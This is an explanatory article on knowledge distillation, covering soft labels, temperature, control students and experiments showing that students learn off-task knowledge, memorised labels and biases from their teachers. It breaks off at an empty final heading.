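# What Student Models Learn from Teachers Beyond the Target Task

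## Teachers, students and knowledge outside the task

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more general, and developers usually want a student that is cheap to run. In a typical case from the chip company Nvidia, Ghita, Desai and Boier's *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) used a general language model, Qwen3-32B, to sort 500,000 financial headlines into 35 classes, and then trained smaller models on its answers. A trading firm that adopts such a student needs it to distinguish headlines about mergers from headlines about dividends, but the teacher can also write software and answer chemistry questions. The firm, or the developer who supplies the student, may reasonably want to know how much of these other abilities the student acquired from the labels. Off-task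 knowledge is any knowledge or ability of the teacher's that the student's task does not require.

The question matters most in practice to a developer who keeps a general model private and releases only narrow students. The developer can monitor how customers use the private model, block some requests and withdraw access, but it can do none of this once a student's weights are on other people's computers. If students learn more than their task, releasing a headline classifier may also release part of what the developer meant to hold back, and a test on 35 classes of headline would not reveal it.

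### Logits, soft labels and the distillation loss

A classifier first computes one raw score for each possible answer. A language model does the same for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. A hard label keeps only the top answer, while a soft label keeps the whole distribution.

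Suppose a teacher reads a headline about one bank buying another and has three classes to choose from. The logits below are invented.

| Class | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 6 | 0.980 | 0.571 |
| Partnership | 2 | 0.018 | 0.257 |
| Dividend | 0 | 0.002 | 0.172 |

At temperature 1 the exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 411.8, so "merger" gets 403.4/411.8, or 0.980. At temperature 5 the logits shrink to 1.2, 0.4 and 0, and their exponentials (3.32, 1.49 and 1) are much closer together. The hard label is "merger" in both columns. The soft label also shows that this headline looks more like a partnership than a dividend, a small piece of financial knowledge that the task didn't require. Researchers call such information "dark knowledge", which *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes as information about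 class similarity that hard labels lack.

Training requires a measure of how far the student's distribution $q$ lies from the teacher's distribution $p$. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models* explains that the order of the arguments matters. With the teacher first (forward KL), the loss rises whenever the student assigns low probability to an answer that is plausible under the teacher's distribution. With the student first (reverse KL), the student can ignore alternatives it lacks the capacity to cover.

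The standard distillation loss goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They combined a term for the soft labels with a term for the correct answer $y$, where one is available:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\big)$$

The superscripts give the temperature, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the soft term and the correct-answer term. Hinton and his co-authors wrote the soft term as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that does not depend on the student. They generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct-answer term. The factor $T^2$ compensates for gradients that shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

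The three-class example shows what the soft term adds. A student with logits of 6, 0 and 2 picks "merger" with exactly the teacher's confidence but ranks the other two classes in the wrong order. Its hard-label loss is 0.021, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher, so that term does not distinguish them. The soft term, including the $T^2$ factor, is 0.031 at temperature 1 and 0.85 at temperature 5, so the same mistake counts about 27 times as much at the higher temperature. In more lopsided cases, the low-temperature signal vanishes. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a dog photograph for which "turtle" has a probability of $10^{-10}$, too small to affect the loss at temperature 1.

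Hinton and colleagues showed that, at very high temperatures, minimising the soft term amounts to matching the student's logits to the teacher's (once each set has been shifted to average zero), including the logits of answers to which the teacher assigns very little probability. Those very low logits may hold real knowledge, but they may also be noise, because the teacher's training hardly constrained them. Hinton and colleagues tested this by experiment and found that intermediate temperatures worked best when the student was much too small to capture all of the teacher's knowledge.

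### What the student receives

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. In logit distillation, the student receives a text and the teacher's probabilities at each position. According to Hugging Face, this amounts to about 150 million values for one sample of 1,000 tokens, so developers often store only some of them. The method in *Let the Data Decide* (2026) keeps the highest-scoring tokens at each position. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind drew 256 tokens per position in proportion to the teacher's probabilities and set the rest to zero. The student does not receive any information that the discarded scores might have carried at that position.

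In sequence distillation, the student trains only on text sampled from the teacher, not on its probabilities. Outsiders often have no alternative because many closed models do not expose their logits through their APIs, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out. A single sample shows which token the teacher chose at each position but not how likely the other tokens were. Over many samples, the frequencies of the teacher's choices still reflect its probabilities.

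When a student is trained on explanations, the teacher provides its reasoning as well as its answer. Qwen3-32B writes a label in one to three tokens, but its reasoning can run to thousands and may include facts about companies, laws or markets that the label omits. The student can learn from the explanation's text alone or from the teacher's logits at each token of it, and Ghita and colleagues tried both. Students do not always learn more from longer explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes small students that gained more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's elaborate reasoning.

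In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. This is meant to address a problem with training a student only on its teacher's writing, which is that once deployed, the student must continue its own writing, mistakes included. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrow student trained on-policy, a 0.8-billion-parameter document reader. The student produces its output for a whole page, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher returns probabilities for candidate tokens at each position. The student therefore receives the teacher's probabilities only in contexts that its own output creates. Those contexts are mostly transcriptions, which plausibly limits what the student can learn from the teacher, though probabilities for the next word of a contract or a medical form may still carry some knowledge of law or medicine.

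The last route is a synthetic corpus. A model writes passages, articles or dialogues in bulk, and the student trains on the text alone, as it would on human writing. The text need not relate to the student's eventual task, so it can contain any fact that the generating model has memorised or that its source documents supply. The headline study comes close to this route. A second model, Nemotron-3-Nano, wrote the headlines, but Ghita and her co-authors left them out of the loss, so their students received the invented news as input without being trained to reproduce it.

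Current developers mix these routes:

- Google DeepMind trained all its Gemma 3 models on teacher logits during pre-training and distilled them again from a large teacher afterwards. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar recipe for the newer family.
- Mistral cut its 24-billion-parameter model down to 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters in turn, and trained each cut-down model on the original's logits using forward KL alone, according to *Ministral 3* (2026). For instruction-following it switched to the logits of a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3.
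- Alibaba's small Qwen3 models train first on text written by larger ones and then on-policy, with the larger models' logits as the target. This is the procedure in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reuses it for models that also take images.
- DeepSeek distilled the written reasoning of its R1 model into smaller Qwen and Llama models, as Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) recount in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it merged more than ten specialist teachers into one student, on-policy and with probabilities for the full vocabulary.

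Nearly all of these students are general-purpose models. Their developers wanted them to learn broad knowledge from their teachers and had little reason to limit it, so their training recipes are a poor guide to what a narrow student would learn. The document reader and the headline classifier are closer to a cautious developer's case.

### Three sources of off-task ability

If a headline classifier can answer chemistry questions, it may not have learned the chemistry from the labels, because students often retain knowledge from earlier training. Ghita and her co-authors made their students by pruning the teacher, which means deleting some of its layers and neurons. Before any training on headlines, the student half the teacher's size scored 40.30 on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. The teacher scores 83.61, and guessing gives about 25. A developer who tested only the finished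 classifier could easily think that the student had learned through distillation what it had retained after pruning.

A student can also learn facts that are written out in the teacher's output. An explanation of why a headline belongs under "regulatory action" might include which agency approves which drugs, and a student that trains on the explanation also trains on that fact. Developers can at least read and search such text and delete passages from it.

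Probabilities and word choices are harder to inspect. In the three-class example, the student learned from two small numbers that a merger resembles a partnership, though no sentence stated this. The extreme case is subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a property of its teacher from teacher output that has no visible connection to that property.

A developer who wants to limit the transfer has to know where the student's knowledge comes from. Filtering the teacher's text can remove stated facts, but removing knowledge that the student had from the start requires a different starting model. If the information lies in the teacher's probabilities, a filter that looks for forbidden content will find no passage to delete, so the developer has to withhold some of the probabilities, change the inputs or change the teacher.

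### Control students and the gap recovered

Almost any further training can change a student's test score slightly, so comparing scores before and after distillation does not show where the gains came from. To find the source, researchers can train a control student in the same way, from the same starting weights, on outputs from a teacher that lacks the knowledge being tested.

Mansurov and colleagues ran such a control with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that scored 26.26% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. After training on number sequences written by a teacher that had studied GPQA questions, the model scored 29.80%. A control student, trained on number sequences from a teacher without the GPQA training, scored 28.28%. The teacher's GPQA training can therefore explain 1.52 points of the 3.54-point gain, or three of the test's 198 questions.

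Comparing a student with a control can also increase its measured gain. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the student of the specially trained teacher rose from 50.00% to 56.31%, while the control fell to 47.44%. The student gained 6.31 percentage points over its starting score and finished 8.87 points above the control.

Differences in points are hard to compare between studies, because teachers and tests differ. A simple ratio helps:

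$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control}}{\text{teacher} - \text{control}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher scores 80 on a chemistry test, the control student 30 and the distilled student 45. The distilled student has recovered 15 of the 50 points between the control and the teacher, or 0.30 of the gap. In another invented study, the teacher scores 60, the control 50 and the distilled student 56, so the student gains only 6 points but recovers 0.60 of the gap. The value is 0 when the student scores the same as the control and 1 when it matches the teacher.

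Researchers have used fractions like this since the early days of distillation. Hinton and his co-authors averaged ten speech-recognition models, which raised accuracy on short slices of audio from 58.9% to 61.1%, then distilled the average into a single model that reached 60.8%. They reported that more than 80% of the improvement carried over (1.9 of 2.2 percentage points, or 86%). However, their comparison model trained on hard labels, so it was not a control student in the sense used here.

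The ratio is only as reliable as its control, and a good control is easiest to get when the experimenters put the knowledge into the teacher. A commercial developer worried about a general model's chemistry knowledge seldom has an otherwise identical model that never learned chemistry. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the teacher knew to begin with, and recovering half of a weak teacher's advantage may matter less than recovering a tenth of a strong one's. When teacher and control score almost the same, the denominator is so small that one or two lucky answers can change the ratio a lot.

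## What soft labels teach about classes and inputs the student never sees

The simplest way to look for off-task knowledge is to leave something out of the transfer set (the inputs on which the student imitates its teacher) and then test the student on it. Hinton and colleagues did this with handwritten digits in 2015. Whatever their student learned about the missing digits had to come from the teacher's dark knowledge, a term Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in their 2014 lecture slides, *Dark knowledge*.

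### The missing digit

The digits came from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher, a large network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, made 67 test errors. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained on hard labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The soft labels removed 72 of the 79 extra errors (91%), though the hard-label network was not a true control student. Hinton and colleagues attributed part of the gain to knowledge about shifted images. The teacher had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels in any direction, but the student's transfer set contained none.

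They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. In a more extreme version, they kept only the 7s and 8s.

| Digits in the transfer set | Change after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | None | 0.74% |
| All except 3 | None | 2.06% |
| All except 3 | Bias for 3 raised by 3.5 | 1.09% |
| Only 7 and 8 | None | 47.3% |
| Only 7 and 8 | Biases for 7 and 8 lowered by 7.6 | 13.2% |

A bias is a constant that the network adds to a class's logit whatever the image. When the transfer set has no 3s, the teacher seldom gives "3" a high probability, so the student learns a bias for 3 that is much too low. This student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Raising the bias by 3.5 cut the errors on 3s to 14, so the student got 98.6% of the 3s right, but it added 22 errors on other digits. The student trained on 7s and 8s had the opposite problem and gave those two answers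 far too often. Lowering its biases for 7 and 8 brought its error rate down to 13.2%. A network that could answer only 7 or 8 would get about 80% of the test wrong, so this student must have recognised most images of the eight digits missing from its transfer set.

The likely explanation is that some 8s and 5s look partly like 3s, and the teacher gives "3" a higher probability on those images. The student learns which shapes raise that probability, and a real 3 has more of them.

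Hinton and his co-authors chose both adjustments to give the best results on the test images, which slightly inflates the adjusted scores. A later reproduction in code, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”*, instead set the bias so that the average probability of "3" matched the frequency of 3s in the training data, about 10.2%. Accuracy on 3s rose from 91.9% to 97.8%, slightly above the teacher's 97.4%. This was a single run, but the adjustment required knowing only how common 3s are, not which images show them.

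The student trained on 7s and 8s was wrong almost half the time when tested, but changing two numbers removed most of those errors. So when a developer sees a student score low on a withheld subject, the student may have the knowledge but seldom give the relevant answer.

The student in the experiment also had an output for 3 among its ten outputs, and it received the teacher's score for "3" on every image. Many narrow students have no output for the classes missing from their training. For example, a headline classifier that receives only the teacher's probabilities for its 35 labels, none of which covers chemistry, cannot learn a chemistry class in this way. A student language model that receives probabilities over the whole vocabulary is closer to the digit network, because it has an output for every word its teacher could use.

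### Why a few inputs can be enough

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, worked out exactly what a student learns in a much simpler setting. Their teacher is a linear classifier for two classes. It multiplies each input $x$ by a list of weights $w_*$, adds up the results to get a logit, and converts the logit into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The student has the same form, with weights $w$, and trains by gradient descent to match the teacher's probabilities on $n$ transfer inputs. The gradient of its loss is

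$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - \sigma(w_*^\top x_i)\big)\,x_i$$

Each term in the sum is a transfer input multiplied by the current difference between the two models' probabilities. Every training step is therefore a linear combination of transfer inputs, so it can change the weights only in directions within their span. Let $P$ be the projection onto that span, so that $Pw$ is the part of the weights inside it and $(I-P)w$ is the part outside.

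Training never touches the outside part, which stays where it started. Inside the span, training continues until the student's logit equals the teacher's on every transfer input, and this happens only when $Pw = Pw_*$. Adding the two parts gives the student's final weights:

$$w_{\text{final}} = P\,w_* + (I-P)\,w_{\text{start}}$$

Phuong and Lampert proved the case in which the student starts at zero and the second term disappears. The same reasoning applies to other starting points. They also showed that when there are at least as many randomly drawn inputs as weights, the inputs span every direction and the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly.

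Suppose the teacher's weights are (2, −1, 3) and the transfer inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These inputs span the first two axes, so $P$ keeps the first two numbers of any list and sets the third to zero. The table compares two students on a new input, (0, 1, 1), for which the third weight matters.

| Model | Starting weights | Final weights | Logit on (0, 1, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
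| Teacher | – | (2, −1, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Student from zero | (0, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Student with earlier training | (0, 0, 3) | (2, −1, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |

The student that started at zero copies two of the teacher's weights and learns nothing about the third, so it puts the new input in the wrong class. The student that started at (0, 0, 3) ends up identical to the teacher. Someone who examined only the finished models would conclude that distillation had passed on all three weights, but the transfer set contained no information about the third. A control student that starts from (0, 0, 3) and trains on a teacher with weights (2, −1, 0) also ends at (2, −1, 3), so the 3 must have been there from the start. This confusion is a constant risk with students that begin as pre-trained models, as many do.

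Adding one more input to the transfer set, (1, 1, 0.01), changes the result, even though this input points almost entirely along the first two axes. The teacher's logit for it is 2 − 1 + 0.03 = 1.03. The first two weights account for 1, so the remaining 0.03 must come from a third weight of 3. The student that starts at zero now recovers the whole teacher, although it learns the third weight thousands of times more slowly than the others. A hard label would show only that the logit is above zero, which would also be true if the third weight were 0 or −3. An 8 that slightly resembles a 3 plausibly works like this third input.

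The formula doesn't hold exactly for deep networks because training changes how their layers transform the inputs, so the transformed inputs have no fixed span. Phuong and Lampert extended their result only to deep networks without nonlinear steps, where a student with small enough starting weights comes close to the projection. For ordinary networks, the formula is a guide to checking which directions the transfer inputs cover and what the student had learned before distillation.

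### Distillation on unrelated images

The inputs need not come from the task if they only have to cover enough directions. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, tested this on image classifiers. They treated distillation as matching two functions, so any image is useful as long as teacher and student receive exactly the same version of it. They showed photographs of food to a teacher that could tell apart 37 breeds of cat and dog, and trained a smaller network to match its probabilities for each breed. The student then classified pets with roughly 30% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing. Images from ImageNet, a large general collection that includes many animals, worked as well or nearly as well as pet photographs, but sometimes needed much longer training.

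Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, cut a single large photograph into many small patches, which they rotated, skewed and recoloured. They then trained a student from random weights to match a teacher's probabilities on the patches. With a busy city scene as the photograph, the student reached 69.0% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, against 69.5% for its teacher. That student was larger than the teacher, and smaller students did less well. Almost none of the 1,000 kinds of object appear in the photograph, yet when the researchers generated images that strongly activated the student's "panda" output, the images showed recognisable pandas.

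The choice of picture made a large difference. The next table gives students' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two benchmarks of small images with 10 and 100 classes.

| Source picture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| Hubble telescope image | 88.2% | 39.7% |
| Bridge | 92.2% | 57.9% |
| City | 93.1% | 64.9% |
| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% |

Detailed, crowded pictures worked best. A student trained on noise learned a fair amount about ten classes but nothing about ImageNet, where its accuracy stayed at 0.1%, the level of guessing. Asano and Saeed also gave the student less of the teacher's output. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 68.7% with all the probabilities, 64.7% with the top five and 60.8% with only the top answer. On ImageNet, it fell from 69.0% with all the probabilities to 43.8% with only the top answer. Withholding probabilities lowered accuracy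 much more when there were many classes, but the student still learned from the top answer alone.

In both studies, the researchers tested the student on classes that its training labels covered. The food photographs were unrelated to pets, but their labels were pet breeds. A developer evidently can't rely on irrelevant inputs to keep a student from learning a subject that its labels cover. Neither study examined whether a student trained on pet-breed labels would also learn to recognise lorries.

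A follow-up paper, *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (Michel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes it easier to separate what the teacher knew from what a student picks up in general. It divides the images in a version of CIFAR with 20 broad classes into five sets. The sets share the same classes but contain different kinds of object, so "fish" might mean sharks in one set and trout in another. The teacher had trained on sets 0 and 1. One student imitated it on set 0 only, while another also received unlabelled images from set 4, which the teacher had never seen.

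| Student's transfer set | Set 1 (teacher trained on it) | Set 2 (teacher did not) | Set 3 (teacher did not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 0 | 37.8% | 45.3% | 36.9% |
| Sets 0 and 4 | 77.2% | 49.0% | 48.5% |

The extra images raised accuracy by 39 points on set 1, but by only 4 and 12 points on sets 2 and 3. The teacher had not trained on sets 2 and 3, so they serve as a rough control, and most of the gain on set 1 probably came from the teacher's training on it. Michel and colleagues suggest that a teacher is unsure about unfamiliar images, and that its spread-out probabilities then carry more general knowledge than a confident answer would.

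Teachers and students in this study all started from pre-trained weights, which helps to explain why the first student already scored 37.8% on set 1, where guessing would give 5%. Both students started the same way, so that can't account for the difference between them, although a teacher may be easier to copy when the student started from the same weights. A much smaller student, which could not have started from its teacher's weights, also gained from the extra images. After learning from three teachers in turn, it averaged 68.7% over sets 0 to 3 with the extra images and 59.0% without them.

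The effect depended on the images and the benchmark. When full-sized students learned from three teachers in turn, images from set 4 raised the average from 61.9% to 71.4% and photographs of birds raised it to 67.0%, but MNIST digits lowered it to 59.8%. Related images lowered the average by almost 2 points on a benchmark built from several collections of digits, and raised it by only 0.4 points on one that mixes photographs with sketches and paintings. The new knowledge was also fragile. When a student went on to learn from two teachers that had not trained on set 1, its accuracy on that set fell by about 38 points. According to *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), researchers have largely left open whether a teacher's probabilities stay informative on inputs unlike its training data, and these mixed results do little to settle the question.

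### Properties that no label describes

A teacher also has properties that don't correspond to any class, such as how much its answers change when the colours in a photograph change. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether students inherit these properties. They trained an ImageNet teacher on images with randomly altered colours, and its answers agreed on 92.5% of image pairs that differed only in colour. A smaller network trained alone, without altered colours, agreed on 71.3%. A distilled student of the same size, also trained without altered colours, reached 82.1%, about halfway between the two. The student's agreement dropped considerably when it was distilled from a teacher with no colour training. Much of the gain therefore came from the colour-trained teacher.

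Students also inherited weaknesses, though the effect was smaller. The researchers made adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a particular network misclassify them. Images that fooled the teacher also fooled a student trained without a teacher 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. In a separate test, images designed to fool an unrelated network worked about equally well on both kinds of student, so distillation had not made the students easier to fool in general.

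In another experiment, the teacher learned digits in three styles: plain grey, on coloured backgrounds, and pasted onto photographs. The students trained only on the grey digits, but the distilled students still did much better on the other two styles than a network trained without a teacher. Ojha and colleagues give an explanation similar to the linear example. The teacher's probabilities show how far each image lies from the boundary between classes, and enough of these distances determine where the boundary runs, even in regions that the transfer set doesn't reach. On coloured backgrounds, the overlap between the student's class regions and the teacher's was 0.42 without distillation and 0.67 with it.

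The same study included a safety-relevant case in which a teacher that classified faces by gender was less accurate for one racial group. The researchers trained students on a different set of faces, chosen so that a network trained without a teacher would be about equally accurate for every group. Distillation raised the students' overall accuracy, but less for the group on which the teacher was weak, so their accuracy became unequal too. The labels covered only gender, and a developer who inspected the balanced transfer set would have found nothing wrong with it.

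Students inherited less when their architecture differed from the teacher's. A convolutional network (an older design that scans an image with small filters) taught by a transformer did not become noticeably easier to fool with the transformer's adversarial images, and it gained less of the transformer's tolerance for colour changes. A developer might try using a different architecture for the student to limit inheritance, but the student could also learn less of what the developer wants it to learn.

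### Students that do not match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, questioned how much students copy their teachers. They distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the teacher's. Simple agreement can be a misleading measure of fidelity because a model with 95% accuracy must agree with any model of 75% accuracy on at least 70% of test examples, even if the two are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with one trained by an independent teacher, which serves the same purpose as a control student.

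Distillation worked as expected on an easy task. The teacher, a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images, got 84% to 86% of the test right. With enough transfer images, a student of the same design agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of the test, so it must have copied most of the teacher's mistakes. On CIFAR-100, a larger student agreed with its teacher far less often, although the two again had the same design. With a small transfer set, this student was more accurate than its teacher, so it cannot have copied the teacher exactly.

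Lack of capacity can't be the main reason, since a student of the same design could in principle match its teacher perfectly. Stanton and colleagues considered two other causes. The transfer set may not contain enough information to tell a faithful copy from an unfaithful one, as with the missing third weight in the linear example. Or training may fail to find the faithful copy, so that student and teacher disagree even on the transfer set. The researchers concluded that training difficulties were a key reason.

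These results rule out any general claim that a student learns everything its teacher knows. But they are less reassuring to developers than they seem, because average agreement can hide large changes on particular kinds of input. Ojha and colleagues also found that distillation hardly changed agreement between teacher and student on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where it was already at least 75%. On images reduced to their edges, however, agreement between one teacher and its students rose from 12% to 30% or more with some methods. A student can therefore be a poor copy of its teacher overall and still learn a good deal from it about inputs that nobody thought to test.

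Longer training may narrow the difference. In experiments by Beyer and colleagues, student models trained for up to a million passes through the data eventually matched their teachers' accuracy on four small and medium-sized datasets, though models with equal accuracy can still make different predictions. Developers can also pass knowledge through models of intermediate size. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), this can help when teacher and student differ greatly, but it risks carrying errors from one stage to the next. Results for longer training are less favourable in language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that, with a very large amount of text, a student with the best possible teacher did only as well as a model trained on the same amount of text without one, and students with other teachers did worse. That comparison covers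 only overall performance, so the two models may still differ in what they know about a particular subject.

### Soft labels as regularisation

Soft labels may instead help through regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely and requires no transfer of knowledge. Soft labels never train a student to be completely certain, so they may improve it simply by making it less overconfident. Hinton and his co-authors also made this point. They trained a speech-recognition model on 3% of their data, and with hard labels its accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell sharply. With soft labels from a model trained on all the data, it settled at 57.0%, close to the full-data model's 58.9%. Regularisation and knowledge transfer could each account for part of that gain.

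The missing digit is harder to explain as regularisation. Suppose a developer softened the labels without a teacher, by giving each wrong answer the same small probability on every image. An 8 that resembles a 3 would then get the same probability for "3" as an 8 that doesn't, so the student couldn't learn what a 3 looks like. The colour experiment is also harder to explain this way, because both teachers supplied soft labels but only one had learned to ignore colour. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) found in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* that students can even recover random labels that a teacher has memorised. Regularisation probably explains some of the improvement on the assigned task, but it can't supply specific facts about inputs that the student never received.

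Hard labels can also pass on much of what a teacher has learned if there are enough of them. In *Distilling Double Descent* (Cotter, Menon and colleagues, 2021), a very large teacher labelled a big collection of new images for the student. In the ImageNet experiments, the teacher trained on about 256,000 images and then labelled about a million more. Soft labels gave better students, but hard labels also worked very well. On ImageNet and on a set of photographed house numbers, simple students of both kinds beat models of the same size trained on the original, smaller set of true labels. Each hard label reveals little about the teacher, but a million of them show in some detail where its boundaries between classes lie. A developer who withholds the probabilities but labels a very large transfer set may therefore still reveal much of what they meant to protect.

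## Memorised facts recovered from soft labels

Digits and photographs have structure, so a student that recognises a digit it never saw may have worked out part of the answer for itself. Random labels rule this out. Suppose someone rolls a die to label each of 1,000 points and shows a student 600 of the labels. Those 600 contain no information about the other 400, so the student can only guess the rest. A teacher trained on all 1,000 labels can only learn them by memorising them. If its student beats guessing on the 400 withheld points, the extra accuracy must have come from the teacher.

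Behrens and Zdeborová randomly assigned points on a plane to three classes. A small teacher network memorised every label, and students trained on 60% of the points. On the withheld points, a student trained on hard labels got about 30% right, roughly the level of guessing, while a student trained on soft labels got about 50%. In a second example with 20 classes, the scores were about 6% and 66%. The hard-label student is a fair control because a student whose teacher lacked the withheld labels would also be guessing. Soft labels therefore closed about 0.29 of the gap between the hard-label student and the teacher's perfect score in the first example, and about 0.64 in the second.

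Soft labels probably carry memorised facts because the teacher has to bend the boundary between classes around a withheld point to fit it, which also changes the teacher's probabilities for neighbouring points in the transfer set. *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025) found the same effect with randomised real-world data.

### Memorised sums and the role of temperature

The next experiment used a task that does have a rule: add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The teacher, a one-layer transformer, trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. Such networks first memorise their examples and learn the rule only much later. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training the teacher at three stages: when it had memorised its sums but learned almost no structure, when it had learned slightly more structure, and when it could answer new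 sums correctly.

Students then trained on part of the teacher's 3,830 sums. With the first teacher and a temperature of 10, they did better on sums that the teacher had memorised but that were withheld from them than on sums the teacher had never seen. With enough soft labels, they got all the withheld sums right. They never learned the rule, even after training five times as long as the teacher, and they did as badly as the teacher on unseen sums.

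At a temperature of 0.1, the soft labels were almost hard labels, and it no longer mattered which teacher had produced them. Students either failed to generalise or eventually discovered the rule. A low temperature therefore prevented students from recovering the memorised sums, but it also removed a benefit of distillation, since at a temperature of 10, students of the third teacher learned to add almost immediately and from fewer examples.

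### How many soft labels are enough

Linear classifiers show when a student can recover everything. Take a teacher with two weights that has memorised three random labels (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Random label | Teacher's logit with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 1 |
| (0, 1) | + | 2 |
| (1, −2) | − | −3 |

A student that receives the first two logits can read off both weights and calculate a logit of −3 for the third input, so it recovers a random label it never saw. Two hard labels would reveal only that both weights are positive, which isn't enough to determine the third label.

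In general, let $n$ be the number of items the teacher trains on, $d$ the number of weights and $\rho$ the share of the items that the student receives. Each logit gives the student one equation, so it needs $\rho n \ge d$ to solve for all the weights. The teacher must also have enough capacity to memorise the labels in the first place. For two classes and large random inputs, Behrens and Zdeborová give these thresholds:

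| Threshold | Condition | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's capacity | $n/d \le 2$ | Teachers that can fit every random label from teachers that have too many to fit |
| Identifiability | $n/d \ge 1/\rho$ | Students that can calculate all the teacher's weights from students that can copy only part of them |
| Student's capacity | Depends on $\rho$; no simple formula | Students that can fit all the labels in their own share from students that cannot |

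The first two conditions can both hold only if the student receives more than half of the items. With 1,600 weights and a share of 80%, the formulas predict full recovery when $n/d$ is between 1.25 and 2, and the experiments gave a range of 1.26 to 1.96. For example, a teacher could memorise 2,400 random labels and pass on 1,920 logits, from which the student could work out the remaining 480 labels. With fewer logits than weights, the student copies only the part of the teacher that its inputs span, as in Phuong and Lampert's linear result. It can still beat guessing, probably because each memorised item has shifted the teacher's weights slightly towards its own label.

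More classes make full recovery easier. In experiments with 2 to 50 classes, the number of items needed to identify the teacher stayed roughly constant as the number of classes grew, because each soft label contained more numbers. The number of items the teacher could memorise increased roughly as $c/\log c$, where $c$ is the number of classes. Language models choose among far more than 50 tokens, but nobody has shown that this pattern continues at that scale.

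### A sudden jump in ReLU networks

Networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) behaved less smoothly. When the teacher had memorised 25,000 items in 100 classes, the student's accuracy on withheld items rose steadily with its share of the soft labels. When the teacher had memorised 100,000 items, increasing the share at first made the student fit even its own training labels less well. At a certain share, its accuracy on both training and withheld items jumped to 100%.

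Behrens and Zdeborová conclude that the student can learn in two ways. It can memorise the soft labels one by one, which leaks a little about the withheld items, or reproduce the teacher's whole function, which leaks everything about them. With 100,000 items, the student ran out of capacity to memorise before it had enough labels to identify the teacher. Small-scale tests for leakage can therefore mislead, because a student just short of the jump to full leakage may look fairly safe.

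Behrens and Zdeborová also tested which parts of the soft labels mattered. Students still did well on a class when the transfer set contained no examples of it, much like the student that never saw a 3, but they did badly when the researchers deleted that class's probability from the soft labels of all the other classes. Deleting even the smallest of the 100 probabilities in each label harmed a student that would otherwise have recovered the teacher. The researchers therefore hypothesise that developers who store only the highest-scoring tokens to save space may also be limiting this kind of leakage.

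The last test used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a classifier on top. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned one of 1,000 classes at random. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the soft labels correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the withheld sequences, respectively. Guessing would get 0.1% right. No student recovered the teacher completely. Teacher and student both started as pre-trained GPT-2 models, which may have made copying easier.

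### New facts in larger language models

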